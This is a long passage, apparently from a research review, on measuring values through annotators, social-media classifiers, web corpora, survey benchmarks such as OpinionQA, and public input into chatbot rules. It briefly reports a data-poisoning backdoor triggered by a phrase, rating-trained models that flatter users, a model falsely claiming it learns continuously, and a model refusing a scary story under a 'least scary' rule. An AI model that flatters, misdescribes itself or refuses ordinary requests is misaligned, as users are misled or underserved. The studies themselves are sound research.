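Talat and colleagues published their critique soon after the launch, and Jiang and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper the next year. Both sides discuss guessing contests like the one the statistician Francis Galton reported in 1907, in which visitors to a fair guessed the weight of an ox and their average guess was very close. Talat and colleagues argue that averaging works there because the ox has a weight that anyone can check on a scale. They consider it a category error to treat moral judgments the same way. They argue that the average mostly reflects the majority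 or the status quo, and their example is prejudice against Roma people, which most of the population holds in some parts of Europe.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that if there are objective moral truths, combining many people's judgments might approach them, as combining guesses approaches the number of marbles in a jar. If there are none, the result still describes what people believe. They don't take a side on whether such truths exist. They accept that a model built only from people's judgments will pick up shared prejudices, and they want to correct it with general principles of justice, following the philosopher John Rawls.

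Even if moral truths exist, the marble analogy is a weak defence of averaging moral judgments, because people who share a prejudice err in the same direction and their errors don't average out. The concession about shared prejudice therefore undermines most of the argument. Averaging is a reasonable way to find out what a group thinks, if the sample is sound and the result is reported along with how opinion was divided.

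Critics and developers also disagree about whether Delphi describes morality or prescribes it. Its developers, Jiang and colleagues, call it a descriptive model of what people think. Talat and colleagues object that an output such as "it's wrong" is a moral judgment whatever the developers intend, and so reinforces the norms it repeats. Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported moral opinions from many countries since 1981 without endorsing them. They add that Delphi is for research and that no one should use it for advice.

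The comparison is unfair because Delphi does not work like a survey. The World Values Survey reports what share of people in a named country gave each answer. Delphi's output gives no percentage and identifies no population, and "it's wrong" does not mean the same thing as "most of our annotators called this wrong". A designer could fix much of this by displaying the annotators' majority view as such. Jiang and colleagues leave predicting the full distribution of opinions to future work.

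Talat and colleagues also see a contradiction in wanting diverse judgments, because a description should include conflicting views, but a system that gives verdicts has to choose between them. Jiang and colleagues reply that moral philosophers routinely start with conflicting intuitions and work towards principles that don't conflict. But Delphi has no step in which anyone weighs one intuition against another, and its makers acknowledge that it doesn't resolve conflicts in the way such philosophical theories require.

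Some of Delphi's judgments aren't moral judgments. Talat and colleagues cite "drinking soy milk if I'm allergic to soy", which Delphi called bad. Doing so is bad for the drinker but doesn't wrong anyone. They also note that "Should I do my homework?" can be a question about what I want, what would serve my goals, or what the rules demand, and only the last is about ethics. The revised paper's replies to critics don't address this objection, and the paper still presents a soy allergy and mixing bleach with ammonia among its examples of good performance. A study of values that used such data would mix health and safety advice with views about right and wrong.

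The two sides are closer on who the annotators were. Talat and colleagues found no evidence for the first version's claims of diversity, and point out that every source dataset drew at least partly on Reddit, whose users are younger and more often male than the general population. The revised paper says that the Norm Bank represents its crowd workers and that Delphi mainly reflects the 21st-century United States. The claim about the United States still goes beyond the data, because American crowd workers are not a random sample of Americans.

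Talat and colleagues would rather not build such systems. They argue that people work out their ethics through debate, where anyone can contest a norm and someone is accountable for it, but that nobody is accountable for a verdict that combines the judgments of thousands of workers. They compare AI to a car with a seat belt, which makes driving safer even though it has no understanding of ethics.

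### Which values does a post express?

Delphi's annotators judged actions, but many researchers want to infer a writer's values from a post. This depends on whether readers can agree on what a post expresses. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested that in *Whose Values?* (2025), using posts from the X feeds of 281 Americans. They had 1,079 people rate 30 posts each, which produced 32,370 annotations of 5,211 posts. People rated from 0 to 6 how strongly each post expressed 19 basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as caring, achievement and tradition.

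The raters agreed very little, even though they had completed a training exercise and passed a short test. Epstein and colleagues measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two people put the 19 values in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The average correlation between two people rating the same post was 0.201.

| Compared with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
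|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts that raters agreed about | 0.294 |
| A model adjusted to that person | 0.334 |

This measure makes agreement look worse than it was. Most posts express few values, so most ratings are zero, and one small difference can change the whole ranking. If two raters agree that a post expresses no values, the correlation is undefined and their agreement is left out of the average. A typical rater was 1.1 scale points away from the average of the others. The gap was 1.6 for humility and caring but 0.4 for personal security, probably because raters hardly ever saw personal security in a post and could easily agree that it was absent.

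The disagreements were often reasonable. One post warned of a strong solar storm. One reader saw caring in the warning, while another thought of the northern lights and saw humility before nature. Another post described an American football player thanking his fourth-grade teacher, which one person read as a story about gratitude and another as one about success. Borenstein (2024), in *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science*, argues that such disagreement can carry information about readers' backgrounds, and that researchers lose this information when they treat the disagreement as noise to remove.

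For 8 of the 19 values, raters' own values helped predict whether they would see that value in a post. Republican raters were more likely than others to see six of the values, including humility and hedonism. Errors in labeling posts therefore depend on who labels them, and a classifier trained on one group's labels will tend to reproduce that group's readings.

That complicates the use of classifiers that score values in millions of posts. Epstein and colleagues describe one that other researchers applied to 11.4 million Reddit comments from 19,000 users. Borenstein and others used their own classifier and found a strongly negative stance towards conformity in Reddit's vegan forum. Both classifiers rely on each post having one correct label.

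Defenders of such classifiers could reply, as defenders of crude sentiment software did, that errors cancel over many posts. Suppose that two readings of a writer's values, based on different posts and different readers, correlate at r = 0.2 across writers. By a standard formula, averages of k such readings correlate at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With 100 posts per writer, this comes to 20/20.8, or 0.96. But the formula assumes that the errors are independent, which might be true if a different person read each post. Here the same classifier scores every post, so it can repeat the same error. If it scores every thank-you to a teacher as a sign of ambition, its score for a grateful writer will be very consistent but wrong.

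The adjusted model in the table doesn't impose a single reading of each post. It uses a person's answers to 25 questions about how strongly certain posts express certain values to predict what that person would see in new posts. That could help a platform build a feed to someone's taste, but it doesn't help an analyst who wants to know the writers' values, because nobody in the study asked the writers about them.

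### Checking scores against the writers' own answers

*On Predicting Personal Values of Social Media Users using Community-Specific Language Features* (Silva, Lo and Lim, 2020) used survey answers from the writers themselves. The 125 participants, all undergraduates in Singapore, completed Schwartz's 56-item survey and shared their Facebook data, including 383,335 posts. For each of five broad values, the task was to distinguish the half of the students who scored highest on the survey from the half who scored lowest. The table gives the chance that a method ranks a random student from the top half above a random student from the bottom half, so guessing would score 0.5.

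| Value | IBM's commercial tool | Earlier word-count method | Silva and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation (tradition, conformity, security) | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Hedonism | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Openness to change | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Self-transcendence (concern for others) | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Self-enhancement (power, achievement) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.78 |

With only 125 students, random guessing would often score 0.05 above or below 0.5, so none of IBM's scores is clearly better than guessing. IBM sold this tool to businesses as a way to infer people's values from their writing. Silva and colleagues suspect that such tools fail partly because their makers train them on other populations. Young Singaporeans write in a mixture of English, Malay and Chinese dialects, and a word list made for Americans misses words such as "chim", which means difficult.

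Their own model did much better. It used an extended word list, the interests and groups on students' profiles, and known relationships between values (people who value tradition tend to care less about novelty). Profile information alone often predicted values about as well as posts did.

The scores are probably too high, because the researchers tried seven settings for the number of word categories and kept the one that worked best on these same students. The students had also removed sensitive posts before sharing their data, so the data lacked some posts that might have revealed the most about their values. And because the model only sorts students into a higher and a lower half, its results don't show how much either half values tradition, or what share of Singaporeans value it.

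Silva and colleagues then applied the model to 85,308 Twitter users in Singapore, none of whom had filled in the survey. The results somewhat reassured them because the predicted values were related to one another much as Schwartz's theory implies. But they had designed the model to exploit those relationships, so it would tend to reproduce them even where its predictions about individuals were wrong.

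## Language models trained on the web: who writes the text and whose opinions come out

Silva and colleagues knew who had written every post in their data and could ask the writers about their values, but developers of large language models know far less about their sources. In pretraining, a base model learns to predict text from a web corpus. In post-training, developers adjust it with human ratings, written rules or other feedback until it behaves like an assistant. A chatbot's answer to a moral question may therefore reflect the people who wrote the web pages, the filters that selected them, or the people who rated the answers.

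### Who writes the pages

The United Nations agency for digital technologies estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet (ITU, 2026). Coverage bias should therefore be much smaller than it was for Twitter in 2008. But the 2 billion people who are still offline differ from those who are online. In high-income countries, 93% of people use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries. The share is also higher in cities (82%) than in rural areas (63%).

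Most people who use the web write few of its pages. About half of websites (49.5%) are in English, followed by Spanish (6.0%) and German (5.9%), according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). Most training corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of over 300 billion web pages. The non-profit acknowledges that its data has always been biased towards English.

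The archive also leaves out pages that require a login, and therefore much of social media, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out. The websites that appear most often in it include blog hosts, Wikipedia, eBay, the European Union's site and Fandom, which hosts encyclopedias written by fans. Many of the people whose tweets the election forecasters counted may hardly appear in the archive.

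In smaller languages, a few sources can dominate. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a corpus with 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 70% of them, more than half of the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. An analyst who treated such a corpus as a sample of what speakers think would conclude that they are very religious, but that result would mostly reflect which books had been translated into their language.

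In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and ranked domains by how many well-connected sites link to them. The top 1% of domains, which include universities, governments and national newspapers, hold about 29% of the pages with enough text to analyse. The other 99% hold the rest, and include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. Ordinary people write such pages, but most of the pages were not meant to express opinions on anything beyond the writer's trade or hobby.

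### What the filters keep

Developers discard much of the crawl because it is full of duplicates, computer code, pornography and standard legal text. Their choices can leave the text much more concentrated in a small share of sites. For GPT-2, OpenAI kept pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) analysed a public copy of that corpus in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* and found that 1% of its domains supplied 75% of the documents. The BBC and the *Guardian* were the largest sources, with 1.5% each. In 2016, 71% of Reddit users were men, and 43% called themselves liberal while 19% called themselves conservative. Reddit users seldom wrote the articles they linked to, so the corpus reflects journalists' writing and Reddit users' interests.

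The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is a widely used filtered version of Common Crawl. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) puts it at about 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Its English version leans heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and American news, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

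C4's makers deleted every document that contained any word on a blocklist, which included "sex" and a number of slurs. The list was originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. Such a rule removes sex education along with pornography, and text by people who use a slur about themselves along with text that uses it as an insult. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found that the filter disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. The loss is a problem for a study of values because people disagree strongly about sexual morality and write a great deal about it.

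Other filters score a page's quality. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish a random sample of the crawl from a reference set of books, Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users had linked to, and favoured pages that resembled the reference set. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this classifier from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. The data has no author names, but the census gives house prices and education levels for each school's postcode.

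Newspapers from larger schools, and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas, scored higher. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by only 5 points, but people usually state what they value in these words. The scores also did not correspond to other measures of quality, such as literary awards and the factual reliability of news sites.

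The newspapers were not a random sample of schools, since all of them used the same website template, and an area's wealth is only a rough guide to a student's wealth. Even so, the study identifies a source of bias that the Twitter forecasts did not have. People enter a filtered corpus only if they write something in a style the filter accepts. If that style is associated with education, being in the data (R in Meng's identity) will be correlated with education even if everybody writes equally often.

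### Machine-written and planted text

Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of the pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 snapshot contained text that a language model had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. These figures imply a share of about 11% in January 2025, so even models whose training data ended then had a good deal of earlier models' writing to learn from.

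In a Pew study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, while Visokay and colleagues put the share for English-only pages at 33% a month later. Both teams used the same detector, Open Pangram, but apparently set it differently. It flagged about 1% of .com pages in Pew's samples from 2021, when almost no pages can have been machine-written, but 4.5% of English-only pages in Visokay and colleagues' early samples.

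Visokay and colleagues then corrected for the detector's mistakes. Suppose that 240 of 1,000 pages are machine-written, and a detector catches 70% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 168 machine-written pages and 38 human ones, or 20.6% of the total. An analyst who knows both error rates can recover the true share:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

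Here that is (20.6 − 5) / (70 − 5), or 24%. Pew reported the flagged share without this correction. The two studies also differ in how much editing counts, so we can't tell from either number how much of the web machines have written. Both found that the share is rising and is far higher on .com sites than on government and university ones. Pew also found signs of AI authorship on over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release, which matters more for future corpora than the share among all pages.

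The correction is least certain outside English. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 17% of pages with no English contain machine text, but the detector caught only 36% of such text in a test that covered few languages and used models from about 2023. For individual sites, *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites earlier work that attributed to AI roughly 40% of news contributions on Medium and Quora and over 5% of new English Wikipedia articles.

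A machine-written page can still express a person's view, as when a roofer has a chatbot polish his complaint about planning rules. But if he asks it for 500 words on why roofs matter, the opinions come from the model, and the next model may learn them as though a person had written them. Visokay and colleagues warn that earlier models increasingly shape the style and norms of later ones. Quality filters may do little to stop this, because they were built to select fluent, impersonal prose.

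People can also plant text deliberately. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared in its input, and that larger models did not need more documents than smaller ones. That is worrying, but it doesn't show that so few documents could change the opinions a model expresses. A rare phrase appears in hardly any other text, whereas a planted view on abortion competes with millions of pages about abortion.

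Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, studied versions of a small model, each trained further on a Reddit forum where a particular group, such as Germans or older people, answers questions. For each of ten groups, the extra training moved the model's survey answers closer to that group's. But the extra training concentrated on one forum at a time, so this doesn't show that a few planted pages among billions would have a similar effect.

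### Scoring a model against a survey

Since nobody can list everyone who wrote the text in a corpus, researchers have tried to infer whose opinions it contains from the models' output. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built a test called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that Pew had asked Americans. They gave the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and compared each model's answers with those of 60 demographic groups.

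A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the researchers took the probabilities of the answer letters A, B, C and D and treated them as the percentages of a population giving each answer, rather than recording only the answer the model chose. The table compares a hypothetical group's answers with a hypothetical model's on a question about how much something worries people. Each running total adds the percentage for that answer to the percentages for the answers before it.

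| Answer | Group | Model | Group's running total | Model's running total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 40% | 70% | 40% | 70% | 30 |
| A fair amount | 30% | 20% | 70% | 90% | 20 |
| Not too much | 20% | 10% | 90% | 100% | 10 |
| Not at all | 10% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The gaps add up to 60 points, or 0.6. This is the distance W between the two sets of answers, the average number of steps along the scale that answers would have to move to turn one set into the other. With N possible answers, the largest possible distance is N − 1 steps, so the score is

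score = 1 − W / (N − 1)

In the example, it is 1 − 0.6/3, or 0.80. The OpinionQA score for a model and a group is the average over all questions, and a perfect match scores 1.

A model could score higher than 0.80 without using the question at all. If it gave each of the four answers a probability of 25%, it would have gaps of 15, 20 and 15 points and a score of 0.83. By this measure it would be more representative of the group than the model in the table, even though the model in the table put the answers in the right order of popularity.

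### What human feedback changed in 2022

All nine models represented Americans in general worse than any of the 60 groups did. On most topics, a typical model was about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. The table gives the scores of two OpenAI models, both now retired: davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with human feedback and released in 2022.

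| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The four base models were closest to moderates and to people on low incomes, and three of the four were closer to conservatives than to liberals. OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closer to liberal, educated and high-income groups. But text-davinci-003 was further than davinci from every group in the table, including liberals, so the change was not the move towards liberals that people often describe. The distance grew most for conservatives and the poor.

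The model scored badly partly because its answers hardly varied. It typically gave one answer a probability of over 99%, which implied, for example, that more than 99% of people approved of Joe Biden. When Santurkar and colleagues compared it with the most common view in each group, instead of the full range of views, it matched liberals and moderates well. The simulated voters' answers also varied too little when researchers recorded only a model's most likely choice.

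The groups that gained on the others resembled the people OpenAI had hired to rate answers. In OpenAI's account of an earlier model, most raters were young and had a degree, and almost none were over 65, an age group that all nine models represented poorly. Santurkar and colleagues do not conclude that the raters caused the shift, because OpenAI had not published who rated answers for the models on sale. Human feedback also does not always have this effect, since AI21's feedback-trained model scored much like the base models.

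The base models' closeness to poorer Americans is harder to explain. Corpora lean towards newspapers and Wikipedia, and the GPT-3 filter favoured writing from wealthy, educated areas, so one would expect the models to be closer to richer Americans. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that base models resemble one another because they learned from similar pools of internet writers, but this doesn't explain why the models are close to poorer Americans in particular.

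The scoring method may explain this result. Suppose a second group answers the question in the table 70%, 20%, 10% and 0%. A model that gives every answer 25% scores 0.83 with the first group and only 0.63 with the second, because the first group's answers are more evenly spread. If poorer Americans' answers are more evenly spread than richer Americans', a base model that is largely guessing will seem to share the views of the poor. Santurkar and colleagues found that their results held when they reordered the answers and reworded the prompts, but a model that spreads its answers evenly would pass both checks.

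### Letters, wording and interviews

Reading opinions from the probabilities of A, B, C and D also creates a kind of measurement error that human respondents rarely cause. Suppose a model gives the letter A a probability of 60% whatever it stands for. The model will look very worried if A is "a great deal", and quite unconcerned if the researcher reverses the list. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) notes that several studies have found that models' survey answers change with the order and labels of the options.

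Santurkar and colleagues also left open whether a model that leans one way in a multiple-choice test leans the same way in conversation. A model's lean can also vary by subject. OpenAI's feedback-trained models, for example, were liberal overall but closer to conservatives on religion. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ceron and others that found most models favoured particular policies, but not consistently enough to credit them with a political worldview. A designer therefore can't use a model's average lean to correct its answers to every question.

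### Other countries

OpinionQA covers only the United States. GlobalOpinionQA, led by Esin Durmus at Anthropic, compares a model's answers with those that people in many countries gave to Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. By default, the model's answers were most like those from the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in another language didn't reliably bring the answers closer to those of that language's speakers. Williams and colleagues report that later work has also found models closer to Western values.

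Translating a question into a language gives a model little evidence of what its speakers think about divorce or taxes if over half of the documents in that language are scripture or encyclopedia articles. This holds even if the model learned the language mainly from text by its speakers, as is presumably the case for Turkish.

Williams and colleagues used the World Values Survey to test whether models capture which views go together, which neither benchmark measures. A model can give the right percentages for every question and still get this wrong. Suppose half of a country wants lower taxes, half wants more public spending, and nobody wants both. If a model gets each percentage right but generates the answers independently, its answers will show a quarter of the population wanting both, which would mislead anyone looking for a policy that most people could accept.

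They used phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, as their base for comparison. They steered it towards ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives, either by describing the group in the prompt, as in the simulated elections, or by using the versions trained on Reddit forums. They asked each version 193 questions 500 times. The forum-trained versions matched the percentages better for eight of the ten groups.

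They then took the 175 questions with ordered answers and calculated how closely the average answers to each pair of questions rose and fell together across the ten groups. The table shows how well the pattern of these correlations in each simulation matched the pattern among people, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Source of the answers | Match with the human pattern |
|---|---|
| Human answers, shuffled at random | about 0 |
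| Versions trained on Reddit forums | 0.09 |
| Groups described in the prompt | 0.16 |
| One random half of the survey against the other | 0.999 |

Both methods produced results much closer to shuffled answers than to real ones, and the method that reproduced percentages better was worse at reproducing relationships. When Williams and colleagues grouped the questions into 12 broad topics, the match for the forum-trained versions fell to about zero.

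These correlations compare only ten overlapping groups, so they show how views differ between groups, not whether the same person holds both views. Phi-3 is also far smaller than the models most people use. The result still undermines the usual way of judging such models, because checking only the percentages would have ranked the forum-trained versions higher and missed their main fault.

### Matched models in 2026

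Comparing davinci with text-davinci-003 could not isolate the effect of post-training, because OpenAI had said little about how it made either model. Grief-Albert and colleagues made a cleaner comparison using three recent open models that are available both before and after post-training: Qwen3-14B from the Chinese company Alibaba and two sizes of Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI. They tested the models on 59 questions about the economy that Pew had asked in 2019, each with four possible answers.

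They tested two skills. To test the first, they had the model answer interview questions as a member of the public or of a particular group, such as Republicans or Protestants, in its own words and without seeing the options. Another language model then sorted the replies into Pew's categories. This avoids the problem with letters, but the second model agreed only moderately well with a human expert. To test the second skill, they asked the model directly what percentage of people would choose each option. The table gives the average distance from the real answers in steps along the scale, as in the OpinionQA score.

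| Model | Interviews, base | Interviews, post-trained | Percentages, base | Percentages, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.35 |

Giving every option 25% would have produced a distance of 0.58. In the interviews, all three base models did better, while two of the three post-trained models did worse. The post-trained models' replies were repetitive, sharing 8 to 14 times as many two-word sequences as the base models' replies. Raising the randomness setting did not solve the problem.

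Base models also shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, also a post-trained model, had similarly exaggerated the gap between male and female voters.

The post-trained models were usually better at estimating percentages. Claude Opus 4.6, which Grief-Albert and colleagues tested only on this task, had a distance of 0.27, the best in the study. That equals 0.91 on the OpinionQA scale, where giving every option 25% scores 0.81. Pew published these results years before the models' training data ended, so some of the accuracy may come from memorized results, as with GPT-4.1 and the Czech election.

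This distinction matters for any proposal to infer people's values from a language model. Post-training damaged the skill an assistant uses to give its own view of eating meat or to speak for a thousand imaginary Americans, but it tends to improve the skill of estimating what share of Americans object to eating meat. That estimate is a forecast of a survey result, so an analyst can check it against Pew's 4%.

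### What comes from the corpus and what post-training adds

Among the matched models, the base models could already reproduce much of the spread of opinion and the pattern of which groups disagree most, so they must have learned these from the corpus. The repetitive answers and exaggerated group differences appeared after post-training. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model plays an assistant who is playing a Republican or a Protestant, and that this narrows the range of what it says. They acknowledge a simpler possibility, that post-training just makes all of a model's output more predictable.

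The source of a political lean is less clear. The 2023 scores suggest post-training, but those models were not matched, and outsiders could not identify the raters their developers used. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) applied OpinionQA to reward models, which learn from human ratings how to score answers. Developers then use them to train assistants. The groups ranked in much the same order for every reward model tested. This is consistent with a lean entering through the ratings, because an assistant trained with a reward model picks up its preferences. However, developers usually build reward models from existing language models, so the shared order could also have come from similar corpora.

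Grief-Albert and colleagues measured accuracy and did not set out to test whether post-training moves a model towards liberals. Repeating the full OpinionQA test on base and post-trained versions of the same models would help to answer that, if the results also included how a model that gave every option equal probability would score with each group. This is possible only for open models, because the companies behind the most capable assistants do not release the base versions.

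## Asking people directly how AI should behave

A developer who wants to know a population's views can also recruit a sample and ask, as pollsters do. Respondents can say how an AI system should act, which most web pages don't discuss. For example, Pew's 4% figure doesn't settle whether a chatbot should mention moral objections when someone wants a recipe for roast lamb, but a developer can ask the public in a survey.

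### From statements to rules

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, had members of the American public write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography, but could not match them on race. Participants had to have read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family in recent months.

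The researchers added this screen because pilot runs without it had attracted spam. They expected little bias, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But many people who have heard of a product have never discussed it, so even with quotas for age and income, the sample represents Americans who take an interest in AI.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, and participants contributed 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and demands that rules could not meet. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the chatbot had no way to report anything. The remaining statements averaged at most about 140 votes each, so chance could shift a statement's support by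 about six points.

Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, and gave each statement a score:

score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing rules. That put the cut-off at 0.723.

Suppose group A is twice as large as group B. A statement that 95% of A and 60% of B support scores 0.57 and fails. One that 75% of A and all of B support scores 0.75 and passes. Overall support is 83% for both statements, so the formula protects the smaller group, but it does not protect a minority scattered across the two groups. If 5% of each group opposed a statement and everyone else supported it, it would score 0.90. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is fair where such people are concerned.

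The formula also removes statements that people disagree about. It excluded both a statement that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Huang and colleagues take the high agreement as a sign that public input could cross partisan lines, but the final list of 75 rules includes some that few people would oppose, such as being friendly, being "worthwhile" and having "the most good qualities".

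### What the public's rules did to the model

The researchers reworded each statement as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a model uses such instructions to compare pairs of answers, and training then favours the answers it chose. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's own, keeping everything else the same.

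The two sets of rules shared about half of their ideas. The public's rules put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people. The two models did equally well at language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested.

On OpinionQA, a test that compares a model's answers with those of Pew's respondents, the public's model scored two to three points lower for every political group. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. People can hold strong opinions and still want a chatbot to keep out of politics. A model trained to repeat the public's opinions, as learned from web text, would have gone against this public's wishes.

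Other effects were probably unintended. One rule favours the response that is "least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model refused and the other model wrote one. Participants who disliked the idea of a scary AI probably did not mean to rule out scary fiction. Another rule favours responses that indicate learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public's model answered that it was designed to learn continuously, while the other correctly answered that its training had fixed its knowledge. The false answer satisfied this rule but broke several others about honesty. Participants had voted on each rule separately, and nobody had asked them which rule should take priority when two conflicted.

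These are single examples. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its rules, and *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write such rules, notes that researchers had not yet investigated this question.

### Judging answers instead of rules

People who judge actual answers can see what a rule would lead to. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. A third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings. OpenAI chose the prompts and used a model to write three of the four answers so that they covered a range of opinions.

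A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models, which participants never read. Its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. This is weaker support for the rules than it seems. If OpenAI counted pairs of answers, random rankings would have agreed half the time. The reasoning model had also already learned from human preferences, so its rankings might have matched people's regardless of the Spec's content. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

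Researchers and a model turned these disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, partly because of risks that participants had not considered, such as large-scale political persuasion. A company has good reason to weigh such risks, but the public's role was advisory, and OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the changes matched what they had meant.

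### What people say they want and what they reward

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected both principles, as in the Anthropic study, and reactions, as in the OpenAI study, from the same people. They recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website for paid research. The British and American samples, of 300 people each, roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, but the full sample leaned white, Western and educated.

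Participants first rated from 0 to 100 how important various qualities were in a language model. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, compared with only 54 for alignment with their own values, and those last ratings varied widely. Participants then typically held six conversations on subjects of their choice, some about their values or a controversy. They rated answers from up to four models to their opening message and said which qualities had mattered in choosing the best.

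The importance people gave a quality in the survey was only weakly correlated with the importance they gave it when explaining their choices. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, found a typical gap of 52 points between a person's highest and lowest ratings in a conversation, so indifference to the answers can't explain the weak correlation. Kirk and colleagues suggest several other explanations. People may not know what they will care about until they see an answer, or may tell researchers what sounds responsible. Or they may sincerely value safety but ask for a recipe, where safety hardly matters. Only the first two would make the survey answers a poor guide.

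Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the participants two years later for *PRISM-X*. The researchers showed them what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, and 92% said it still reflected their preferences. Participants then compared four models without knowing which was which. Two were versions of Meta's Llama that the researchers had trained on the PRISM ratings, and participants preferred these to the ordinary version. But the trained models flattered and agreed with users more, and acted more like friends. Participants gave higher ratings to answers with these traits, even after the researchers adjusted for length.

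People's stated wishes were stable, but training on their ratings still produced more flattery. People may enjoy flattery in a short conversation even though few would ask for it. Behaviour that requires no rating was an even poorer guide to what people approved of, as was the case with mentions of German parties. The model that a participant spoke to first, or wrote to most, was the one they said they preferred only about 30–39% of the time, compared with 25% for picking one of the four at random.

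GPT-4o was not a reliable substitute for asking individual participants. When it played each participant, it ranked the four models much as people did overall, but it identified the individual's favourite in only 32% of trials, or 40% when it could read that person's conversations. By comparison, participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

### One word, several wishes

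Before their conversations, PRISM's participants also described how an AI should behave in a few sentences. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted these answers by the values they mention in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*. The table gives the most common request and three traits that some people rejected.

| Trait | Participants who mentioned it | Of these, wanted it | Mixed | Rejected it |
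|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 49% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Influencing users' opinions | 19% | 4% | 2% | 94% |
| Behaving like a human | 15% | 57% | 10% | 33% |
| Limits on content | 11% | 65% | 11% | 23% |

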